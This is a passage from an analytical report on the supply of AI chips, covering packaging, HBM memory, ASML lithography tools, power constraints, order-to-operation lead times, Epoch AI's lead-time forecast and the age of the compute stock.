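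Chip designers also have alternatives to TSMC for packaging, but few for leading-edge wafers. Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some of its H200 chips, and Google and Amazon have begun to adopt a competing packaging method from Intel. However, each accelerator needs more packaging than before. A lithography tool can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters at once. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times that area and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area.

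### Memory

Memory makers build HBM from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4 nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues' scenarios for falling phone and PC sales imply that HBM made up about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026. At three to four times the area per bit, that 9% would occupy roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. Making more HBM therefore means making much less ordinary memory until the industry has more factories.

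Patel estimates that new memory factories will not help much before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and had largely stopped building factories. After AI models began to process longer texts, which takes more memory, about a year passed before memory prices rose, and the companies took another three to six months to begin construction. A memory factory takes about two years to build. Micron has tried to shorten the wait by buying a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older chips.

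The memory makers also had less reason to favor HBM in 2026. They used to give it their extra wafers because it was clearly more profitable than ordinary memory, but by March the price of ordinary memory had risen so far that its profit margins were close to or even above those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues expected accelerator companies to have to pay more for additional HBM in contracts for 2027. Nvidia's demand for very fast HBM4 further reduces the usable supply, because memory makers struggle to reach the required speed without discarding many chips.

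Orders for lithography tools show that memory makers are now expanding. Asked in July 2026 about 75% growth in ASML's memory business, management attributed it to new capacity for both HBM and ordinary memory, and to newer kinds of DRAM that need more lithography steps (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). This growth is in ASML's sales, so memory output will rise later and by less.

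### The tools behind the wafers

Processor and memory factories both depend on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard kind at around 65 tools in 2026. It plans to raise that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. (A newer kind, called High-NA, prints finer patterns, but TSMC does not plan to adopt it until 2030.)

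EUV machines print only the finest layers, about 20 of the roughly 70 lithography layers on a 3-nanometer wafer. Machines that use the older deep-ultraviolet technology print the rest. ASML plans the same percentage increases as for EUV for its most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, from around 130 in 2026, so the supply of both types should grow together for now.

Even this expansion looks too small. According to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026), ASML warned in October that its planned supply would not fully meet AI-driven demand in 2027 and 2028. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company was by then looking for ways to exceed the second 30%, and that some customers had expressed interest in tools for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist cautions that interest is not an order and that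 customers can still change their forecasts before delivery.

ASML told analysts that the planned increases need no new cleanrooms. Patel says the difficulty is with ASML's suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 per tool by Patel's recollection, and probably employs fewer than a thousand people on that work, all highly specialized. Other parts come from San Diego and Connecticut, and the full network includes thousands of suppliers. Each company in the chain also tends to reduce the forecast it receives before placing its own orders, because people in the industry remember earlier busts.

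### Patel's estimate for 2030

Patel uses the supply of EUV tools to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. The first step is to count the passes needed for a gigawatt of AI chips, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV tool. A gigawatt requires 55,000 3-nanometer wafers at 20 passes each, or 1.1 million passes. Memory and 5-nanometer wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

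Producing a gigawatt of AI chips takes 2 million EUV passes. An EUV tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 591,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of yearly output therefore needs 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to three and a half. Together these tools cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of finished data center costs around $50 billion. Buyers could pay far more for the tools without changing the economics much, but ASML would still have difficulty making them quickly.

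Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 more that year and 80 the next, rising to 100 in 2030, which would bring the total in use to about 700. At three and a half tools per gigawatt, 700 tools could produce 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. By comparison, Patel estimated in March that the United States would add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

The most important assumption is that every EUV tool makes AI chips, but chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which alone would take a quarter of the total. If half the tools made AI chips, the limit would be 100 gigawatts.

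Patel's forecast for ASML already looks low. In March, Patel thought ASML would make only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade, even if it expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML was studying production at that level for 2028. The next table repeats the calculation with ASML's plans, starting from 275 tools, the middle of Patel's range.

| EUV tools made per year | Made in 2026–2030 | In use at the end of 2030 | Yearly limit if all serve AI (gigawatts) | If half serve AI |
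|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, rising to 100 in 2030 (Patel) | 430 | 705 | 201 | 101 |
| 65, then 85, then 110 from 2028 on | 479 | 754 | 215 | 108 |
| 65, then 30% more every year | 588 | 863 | 247 | 123 |

The limit depends much more on AI's share of the tools than on how many new tools ASML makes. In the last row, ASML makes about 186 tools in 2030, nearly twice Patel's number, but the limit is only 23% higher because most of the tools in use date from earlier years.

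Other simplifications could make Patel's estimate too low or too high. Patel deliberately ignored improvements in the tools, which would raise the limit by allowing more passes per tool. ASML wants to double the power of the tools' light source and sells upgrades for machines already in factories. Its sales of service and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.49 billion in the first. But the oldest tools are slower than average, and a tool delivered late in 2030 would produce almost nothing that year, because customers need months to reassemble and test it. The estimate also requires enough cleanrooms for all 700 tools, and a lack of cleanrooms held back both TSMC and the memory makers in early 2026.

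The computing power per gigawatt also varies between chips. Later chips do more calculations per watt, so 200 gigawatts in 2030 would provide more compute than 200 gigawatts of Rubins. When silicon is scarce, designers can run more power through each chip. Patel suggests that doubling the power per square millimeter might yield 20% more performance, in which case the same wafers would count as twice as many gigawatts but do only 20% more work.

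Chiam and colleagues' figures imply about 350,000 Rubins per gigawatt, and Dean projected that one Rubin would equal six H100s. Two hundred gigawatts of Rubins a year would then be roughly 420 million H100-equivalents. If the stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, buyers would need to add about 5.5 billion in 2030. To meet that demand, even with every EUV tool in the world used for AI chips, the chips of 2030 would have to provide 13 times as much computing per gigawatt as Rubin. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance per chip every two years, which could reach 13-fold in four years, but newer chips also use more silicon and power, so the gain per gigawatt is smaller.

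### Whether electricity is the tighter limit

Others, including Elon Musk, expect electricity to run short first, because of long waits for grid connections, gas turbines and transformers. Patel's interviewer recalls Musk saying that the wait for certain turbine blades extends beyond 2030 and that nobody could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth. Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts of computing a year into orbit, where solar power needs no grid. Bob Burnett says Bitcoin miners can wait years for a grid connection in places like Texas, and the same applies to AI data centers.

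The turbine numbers support this worry. The interviewer cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens, the three makers of the most efficient gas power plants, could together supply about 60 gigawatts a year. Only part of that would go to AI. Patel's 200 gigawatts includes only the power the servers draw. Cooling and conversion losses add 20–30%, so the sites would need 240 to 260 gigawatts, plus spare generators for maintenance and breakdowns.

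Patel replies that buyers have many other ways to generate electricity. SemiAnalysis tracks at least 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including converted aircraft engines and ship engines, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders for data centers. Buyers can also use fuel cells, wind, and solar panels with batteries. Patel expects about half of new data center capacity at the end of the decade to run on power generated on site instead of the grid. The American grid can supply roughly a terawatt, and utilities keep about a fifth of that for peak demand on a few hot days. Patel argues that if batteries or backup plants covered the peaks, data centers could use those 200 gigawatts for the rest of the year.

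Cost is the strongest part of this argument. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and some alternatives cost as much as $3,500. For a one-gigawatt data center, the difference is $2 billion, or 4% of its $50 billion price. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the full cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. A company that can earn far more than that from each chip will accept inefficient generators.

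But Patel's own numbers leave less spare power than they seem to. The 200 gigawatts of spare grid capacity can be used only once, while 200 gigawatts of chips would arrive every year. If additions rose by the same percentage each year, from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2030, the servers added over those five years would need about 430 gigawatts, or more than 500 with cooling and losses. That would take all the spare grid capacity and another 300 gigawatts or more from new generators, unless many of the chips went abroad. If only half the EUV tools were used for AI chips, the power needed would be much easier to supply. Patel also concedes that the rules for using the grid's spare capacity are difficult and that labor is a huge constraint. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak, so building 100 gigawatts at once with the same number of workers per gigawatt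 would take over 400,000.

The evidence suggests that chips will be the tighter limit in 2026. In January, TSMC's management said that the large cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years ahead and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck. In October, it said that demand still exceeded supply even after accounting for customers' power, finances and construction, and that it had sent teams to inspect American sites. TSMC was answering investors who feared a slowdown in AI spending, so it had a reason to sound confident. But Google's behavior also suggests a chip shortage. Patel says that Google has had to fill data centers with Nvidia's chips because it couldn't get enough of its own, so the buildings were apparently ready before the chips.

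If power were the limit, finished accelerators would sit in warehouses, as mining machines did in late 2021. Local power shortages may well exist. Patel mentions that several cloud companies were missing their targets because of data center delays. High rents for older chips don't show whether chips or power are the limit, because a shortage of either makes an H100 that already has a rack and electricity more valuable.

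### Which inputs can grow by a percentage

Packaging lines, data centers and generators can probably keep growing by a steady percentage for some years, because many companies can build them and a larger industry can train more people and open more sites at once. Shortages of electricians and delays in permits and grid connections may slow this growth in some places.

Production of processor and memory wafers depends on the number of EUV tools in use, which grows by the number ASML delivers. ASML's planned deliveries would increase the number in use by about 24% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 26% in 2028, close to the 1.25-fold yearly growth in chip production that Dean expected after 2027. If ASML then stayed at 110 tools a year, factories could add about 31 gigawatts to their yearly output every year, which would mean growth of 21% in 2029 but only 15% in 2031. To keep the wafer supply growing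 by a fixed percentage, ASML and its suppliers, including Zeiss, would also have to increase their own production by a percentage each year.

In the short run, AI chip production grows in steps as new factory space opens. No matter how many tools ASML ships, TSMC and the memory makers need space to install them, and much of that space won't open until late 2027 and 2028.

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than factory capacity because AI has taken a larger share of factory output, but that share can't exceed 100%. AI is expected to use 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. That would increase AI's supply by over 40% even if TSMC added no capacity. Taking all the remaining wafers after that would add only another 16%. AI companies could gain share again when their chips move to TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which was used only for phone chips in early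 2026.

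## What determines the time from order to operation

A chip that TSMC starts making today will take about half a year, at best, to begin running AI models. A customer who orders one today may wait much longer, because earlier orders come first and the data center may not be ready. Lead time runs from placing an order to receiving the goods, so it excludes the time needed to install the hardware and supply power. Growth slows if the total delay keeps getting longer, while a constant delay only postpones it.

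### From order to operation, step by step

An order first waits until the foundry has free capacity. The foundry then builds each wafer layer by layer. As a rule of thumb, this takes one to one and a half days per lithography layer, so a 3-nanometer wafer with about 70 layers needs 10 to 15 weeks. A foundry can rush a few wafers by moving them to the front of the line at every tool, but then the others take longer.

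After the foundry finishes a wafer, workers cut it into chips, package them and test them. This takes a few weeks for mining chips and longer for accelerators because of their high-bandwidth memory. A memory stack takes roughly half a year to make, so memory makers have to start before the foundry does for both parts to be ready together.

Installation is the stage that differs most between mining machines and AI racks. A mining machine needs a shelf, a power cable and a network connection, and it can earn bitcoin the same day. An AI rack may link 72 chips and draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, so technicians have to connect cooling pipes and network cables and then test everything. Patel says around 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to be removed after installation. Some only need plugging back in, but others go back to Nvidia or its partners for repair.

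| Step | Mining machine | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Queue for factory capacity | Little or none in 2026, months in 2021 | Up to a year or more |
| Wafer processing | About 3 months | 3–4 months, with memory made in parallel |
| Packaging and testing | A few weeks | 1–2 months |
| Assembly | 1–2 weeks | 2–8 weeks |
| Shipping | Days by air, about a month by sea | Days to weeks |
| Installation | Hours to days | A few weeks to 6 months |
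| Site and power (in parallel) | Months | 1–4 years, sometimes more |

The factory and shipping times are rough estimates and vary by company and product. They add up to four or five months for a mining machine and about five to fifteen months for an AI server if there is no queue and the site is ready. Miners could skip most of the steps in 2026 because manufacturers had unsold machines in stock.

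Buyers of AI chips have also received them sooner than these steps would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of GPUs took around half a year, citing Meta's six-month wait for 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Nvidia can deliver this quickly because it orders wafers and memory before its customers order chips. More recent buyers have had to plan further ahead. According to *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter by ambitioncapital, Nvidia allocates its advanced chips to customers who commit 12 to 18 months in advance.

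### The slower path sets the date

Companies usually order chips and prepare the site at the same time. The project then takes

the longer of (chip delivery, site and power) + installation.

Suppose the chips take 12 months, the site takes 20 and installation takes two. The data center opens after 22 months. Getting the chips in six months instead of 12 would save no time. Finishing the site five months sooner would save all five, but finishing it ten months sooner would save only eight, because installation would then have to wait for the chips.

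Either the hardware or the site can take longer to get ready. Miners had machines but no racks in late 2021, while Google had buildings but too few of its own chips in early 2026. A finished building may also lack power. The ambitioncapital newsletter describes nearly 100 megawatts of completed data centers in Santa Clara, California, that cannot open until the local grid is upgraded.

If a buyer knows that a site will take 20 months to build and that chips take 12 months to arrive, they can order the chips eight months after work on the site starts. Ordering too early leaves expensive hardware idle. Patel points out that if a chip lasts five years, a six-month delay uses up 10% of its life. Delays cause miners an additional loss because each machine earns less bitcoin as the network grows. In 2023, when hash rate doubled, a machine's starting bitcoin income would have been about 30% lower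 if it had started six months late.

Delays are common partly because a site needs many things and can't open until the last one arrives. If a site needs six items and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all six do is 53%.

A data center that the former mining company Core Scientific was building in Denton, Texas, had several of these problems at once. Core Scientific planned to begin handing over space to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by mid-2025, but in late October satellite images still showed several buildings without cooling equipment. In the SemiAnalysis report *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) trace the delay to permits, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's newer systems. They also suspect that a transformer exploded.

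Getting electricity often takes longest. Futurum Group's *Is the AI Data Center Gold Rush Unsustainable?* gives 12 to 18 months for building a data center and three to seven years for building new grid-connected power generation. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Large electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Some transformers can't be delivered without a type of bushing, a small part for which suppliers quote three to five years.

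Speed can therefore be worth more to a developer than cheap power. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models the costs and revenues of data centers, finds that the time it takes to get power matters most, although policymakers tend to emphasize energy costs and tax incentives. This helps explain why developers will pay extra for on-site generators.

### Waiting time equals backlog divided by output

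The length of the queue follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. In a steady queue, the average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the average wait. For a factory this means

waiting time = backlog / output.

If a factory ships 100,000 accelerators a month and customers have 300,000 on order, a new order waits three months. If the order book triples to 900,000 and output doesn't change, the wait triples to nine months.

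The factory still ships 100,000 accelerators a month, so the longer wait hurts the latest buyers but doesn't reduce the total number of chips delivered. In a supply-limited market, the waiting time only measures the backlog of orders relative to output.

When output is changing, a new customer's wait depends on future output. If the factory raised production by 5% a month, it would clear those 900,000 orders in under eight months instead of nine. If customers kept ordering 120,000 accelerators a month from a factory that could make only 100,000, the backlog would grow by 20,000 a month. The wait would lengthen by a fifth of a month every month, or 2.4 months over a year.

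Nvidia's accounts suggest that its suppliers' backlog has grown much faster than their output. In January 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy $95.2 billion of supplies, 1.4 times its quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion (Fortune, 2026). By November, these commitments had reached $390 billion, 3.4 times its quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). This comparison assumes that both articles count commitments in the same way.

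Those ratios don't translate directly into waiting times. Nvidia pays its suppliers less than it charges its customers, so each dollar of commitments covers more than a dollar of future sales. Some of the commitments may also pay for new factory capacity. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other components that should provide more supply in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's backlog could therefore grow faster than the wait for an ordinary order.

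Chipmakers also have to wait for manufacturing equipment. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reports that TSMC executive Cliff Hou said the company's demand for equipment rose 90% between the end of 2025 and July 2026. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put equipment lead times at up to eight months. When equipment takes longer to arrive, factories take longer to raise output, so a queue for chips can last longer than chipmakers expect.

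Little's law also gives the wrong answer if many orders in the queue aren't serious. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom demand from data centers that are unlikely to be built. Without it, the queue would be about a quarter as long. Texas has since introduced a minimum study fee of $100,000 and requires developers to prove they control the site, and speculative requests have begun to slow.

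Equipment makers filter out weak orders by asking for money in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15% of the price to hold a place in the queue. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main lines of equipment three to four years ahead, so a few cancellations would shorten the queue without leaving the factories idle.

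A supplier does not have to serve customers in the order they arrive. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for many more chips, TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps provide 5 to 10% more in 2026. Nvidia had already placed orders it could not cancel. If total output is fixed, delivering sooner to one customer makes others wait longer.

### Chips sold and chips running

Chips also wait between being sold and being switched on. By Epoch AI's figures, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were running. The difference of 4 million comes from an assumed lag of one quarter, not from a count of idle chips, so the 16 million is everything sold by the end of September. With a lag of two quarters, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the number running at 12 million.

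The true lag is uncertain. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Patel says some cloud companies still take six months. Chip designers may also record a sale when they deliver chips to a server manufacturer, so the lag can include assembly and shipping as well as installation.

A gap of this size can occur even when nothing has gone wrong. By Little's law, if buyers purchase 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter and each takes a quarter to start running, 4 million will always be bought but not yet running. That is a large share of all chips sold because so many were bought recently. With a three-month lag, about 26% of all chips ever sold would not yet be running if the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, but about 7% if it grew 35% a year. A growing lag would be a better sign of a shortage of sites or power than a large gap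 would.

### Delayed growth and slower growth

If the delay between sale and operation is always *L* years, the running stock today equals the stock sold as of *L* years ago. If the stock sold multiplies by *R* each year, the running stock grows at the same rate and is always *R*^−*L* times the stock sold. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a permanent extra delay of three months would reduce the running stock by 26%, but its growth rate would eventually return to its previous level.

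Growth slows while the delay is getting longer. Suppose anyone who orders a year later has to wait *m* years longer. Orders placed over one year then arrive over 1 + *m* years, and the yearly multiple falls from *R* to

*R*^(1/(1 + *m*)).

If waits lengthen by three months every year and orders grow 3.3-fold a year, running capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year. Once waits stop lengthening, running capacity grows 3.3-fold a year again, but it stays permanently below the level it would have reached without the longer waits. If waits shorten, running capacity grows faster than orders for a while. CoreWeave's faster installation would have had this effect in 2025.

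The same reasoning applies to the factory with too many orders. Customers order 120,000 accelerators a month and waits lengthen by 0.2 months every month, so the factory delivers 120,000/1.2, or 100,000, a month. Its limited capacity causes both the longer waits and the limited deliveries. A forecast that caps chip output and then subtracts more for the growing queue would count the shortage twice.

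Construction or power delays can limit growth even when chips arrive on schedule, because each new generation of sites may take longer to finish than the last.

### How long large data centers take to build

Estimates of build times vary widely because they use different start and end points. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for Epoch AI's database of sites designed to reach a gigawatt or more. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that delivery can take more than four years from when a developer buys the land.

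Putting up the building is often the quick part. Epoch AI estimates a site's opening date from satellite images, normally assuming 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the images show no cooling or power equipment by then, Epoch AI estimates a later date.

A New Jersey data center that the developer DataOne built for the cloud company Nebius shows why the last part takes so long. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. It used factory-made sections, and the outer walls went up quickly. But suppliers delivered some equipment late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than the walls had. The first 25 megawatts were ready around October, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the other 25 followed in January or February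 2026. They still consider 10 to 11 months very fast.

More money can't always shorten the wait. Oracle expected to hand over a large site in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. It first planned to run the site on gas turbines, but in April 2026 it withdrew the permit applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit less. The fuel cells also needed gas from a new pipeline, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Federal regulators then opened a longer review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to get its first power in 2029.

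Sources disagree on how many projects are late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a report by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 gigawatts had been announced with no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. A later analysis reported by Tom's Hardware found possible delays at 40% of AI data center sites. Construction executives described shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

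Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that many of the delayed projects were never realistic, because their developers had no customers, permits or equipment. SemiAnalysis's forecast of how much the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% over six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has an interest in defending it, but another vendor's figures also suggest that many announcements were unrealistic. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) counts nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, that were once supposed to open in 2026. SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 gigawatts, to open that year.

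A project can miss its announced date even when construction is getting faster. SynMax used satellite images to track 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build took five months less than its older baseline. Late projects are therefore weak evidence that lead times are growing, because developers may simply have announced dates they could not meet.

### Epoch AI's case for longer lead times at larger scale

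In 2025, Epoch AI argued that the growth of AI compute would soon slow because bigger investments take longer to complete. Its argument begins with uncertainty about profits. An investor who paid for a thousandfold expansion at once would lose an enormous amount if the demand did not come. It is safer to expand tenfold, release products, and see how much they earn before deciding whether to expand again.

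How fast a company can grow in this way depends on how long each round takes. Epoch AI estimated the lead time for different amounts of investment by a single AI company:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
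| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Companies can reserve rented GPUs within days. Buying tens of thousands involves negotiation and delivery, and buying hundreds of thousands may require a new building. At a gigawatt or more, the company may also need a new power plant. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, because ASML's tools alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory must then install them and learn to make chips with few defects. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits and preparation.

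Epoch AI concluded from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, and a straight line fitted through the midpoint of each range has almost exactly that slope. However, the lead time grows faster at the largest scales, where OpenAI already was. Going from a $3 billion data center to a $300 billion factory adds about three years, or about 1.5 years per tenfold increase.

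Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

### Checking the five-year delay

A company that starts at $15 billion in mid-2025 and grows 2.2-fold a year would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, in late 2030. The increase is 67-fold, or about 1.8 tenfold steps. If each step adds one year to the lead time, the last order arrives 1.8 years late, in 2032, which is three years earlier than Epoch AI's date.

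The delays have to accumulate to reach 2035. Suppose the company waits for each expansion to start running before it commits to the next, so that every expansion also delays all the later ones. A year of 2.2-fold growth is 0.34 of a tenfold step, so after *n* such years of growth the lead time is 0.34·*n* years longer than at the start. Adding up the extra waits along the way gives a total delay of about

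0.34 · *n*² / 2.

With *n* at 5.3, this comes to 4.9 years and puts the trillion-dollar stock in 2035. Epoch AI states that the delays accumulate, and adding them in this simple way gives the date in its forecast.

The article is less consistent about how large each delay is. After using one year per tenfold increase throughout, Epoch AI adds near the end that lead times might increase by "4 months instead of 8 months" per step. The choice changes the forecast considerably:

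| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | $1 trillion if delays don't accumulate | $1 trillion if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 | 2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |
| 12 months | 2032 | 2035 |

If each step adds a year that doesn't carry over to later steps, the stock still grows exponentially, but 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If the delays accumulate, growth keeps slowing, to about 1.3-fold a year by the time the stock reaches $1 trillion. Most of the slowdown Epoch AI predicts therefore comes from assuming that companies wait for one expansion to finish before starting the next.

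Companies already pay for future expansions before current ones are finished. Patel says that Google's 2026 budget of about $180 billion includes data center construction for 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Nvidia is paying now for supplier capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028. If lead times grow, companies that overlap projects can order earlier, and if they judge the delay correctly, capacity can still arrive on the original schedule. But they have to commit more money before they know what the last expansion earned, and investors may at some point refuse to fund this, especially if revenue disappoints.

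The longest lead time in the table may also overstate how long a single company would wait. TSMC builds factories for many customers and starts before it has every order. A company that needs $300 billion of chips would wait four to five years only if nobody had already begun building enough factories.

### Fast builds, and growth since the forecast

Epoch AI acknowledged that some companies build much faster than its table suggests. xAI completed its Colossus data center in Memphis, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. But xAI put the chips in an idle appliance factory, so it didn't have to build the outer walls. Other companies can do the same only where they can find a suitable building with enough power.

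According to SynMax, Meta put GPUs in climate-controlled tents at one site rather than wait for the permanent buildings to be finished. Meta cleared the land in late April 2025 and had the first structures up eight weeks later. This was the fastest project in SynMax's sample, though Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the industry as a whole. SynMax treats the tents as outliers because they carry more operational risk.

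SynMax found that large sites took no longer than small ones in 2025, which is a more general challenge to Epoch AI's table. Standard designs and factory-made parts let developers put up many buildings at once. But large campuses made up 94% of the sample, which leaves only about eight smaller projects for comparison if that percentage is based on the number of projects. SynMax also started timing at land clearing, so its results exclude years that a developer may have already spent waiting for a grid connection. The study is good evidence that construction need not take longer at larger sites, but it provides little information about delays in getting power.

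Projects of similar size can take very different amounts of time. Epoch AI cites a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, planned for completion two years after construction began, and Meta's Hyperion, a site of over 1.5 gigawatts that was due to take four to five years.

So far, OpenAI has grown faster than Epoch AI's forecast implied. Epoch AI started from 2.2-fold growth a year and expected it to slow, but OpenAI's data center capacity tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. GPU rents rose about 30% in early 2026, but even if OpenAI paid that increase on all its compute, $50 billion would buy about 2.3 times as much compute as it bought in 2025.

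Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Both trends extend to 2028, so they depend partly on sites that companies haven't finished yet.

One year of fast growth doesn't refute a forecast about 2035. OpenAI expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, slower than the recent tripling. Longer lead times could be starting to slow growth, but a lack of money or chips would have the same effect.

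AI companies have also avoided long lead times by renting computers that others had already built. Epoch AI assumed in its table that a company could do this only for investments under $30 million. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic gained this compute without waiting for a new building, but the deal did not increase the world's total.

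## How reliance on the newest machines can make a shortage feed itself

A company short of compute can rent machines from another owner, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but only if that owner has some to spare. When capacity is growing fast, few owners do, because most of the world's machines are new and already in use. A shortage can also prolong itself by changing how buyers behave. Owners of efficient machines earn more and order more, large buyers reserve the factories' output, and long waits lead everyone to order earlier.

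Each of these is a possible feedback loop, in which the shortage makes itself worse. They keep demand above supply for longer or determine which buyers go without, but none of them reduces the number of machines that factories make.

### How much of the capacity is new

Suppose the stock multiplies by *G* in a year and owners retire nothing. Last year's stock is then 1/*G* of today's, so the share of capacity less than a year old is

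1 − 1/*G*.

The share less than *n* years old is 1 − *G*^−*n*. The table applies this formula to three growth rates. The last column shows the gap if a quarter of the next year's planned additions fail to arrive, relative to the stock at the start of that year.

| Growth per year | Under one year old | Median age | Over three years old | Gap if a quarter of additions fail to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
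| 30% | 23% | 2.6 years | 46% | 8% of the stock |
| 2-fold | 50% | 1 year | 13% | 25% |
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 7 months | 3% | 58% |

A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents that grows 3.3-fold in a year should gain 46 million. If a quarter of those don't arrive, buyers are short by 11.5 million, more than half their starting stock. At 30% growth, the same one-quarter shortfall would be only 1.5 million.

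Owners could fill an 8% gap, but not a 58% gap, by running their machines a little harder or keeping some past their retirement date. Keeping chips for a fifth year instead of retiring them after four raises the stock by 12% at 30% growth, but by only 0.6% at 3.3-fold growth, because so few chips existed that long ago.

AI companies seem to have almost no idle chips that could ease the shortage. According to a summary by VectorShift, Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that the clouds were sold out and that customers were fully using three generations of its chips, including Ampere, which dates from 2020. In August 2026, Nvidia said again that every cloud it supplies was using its chips fully (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, but the high rents on older chips support its claim.

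Retirement makes the stock even younger. If the stock grows by a factor of *G* and owners retire a share *d* of the old stock, new hardware makes up 1 − (1 − *d*)/*G* of the total. With 30% growth and 11% retirement, that share is 32%, compared with 23% without retirement.

### Chip generations and mining fleets

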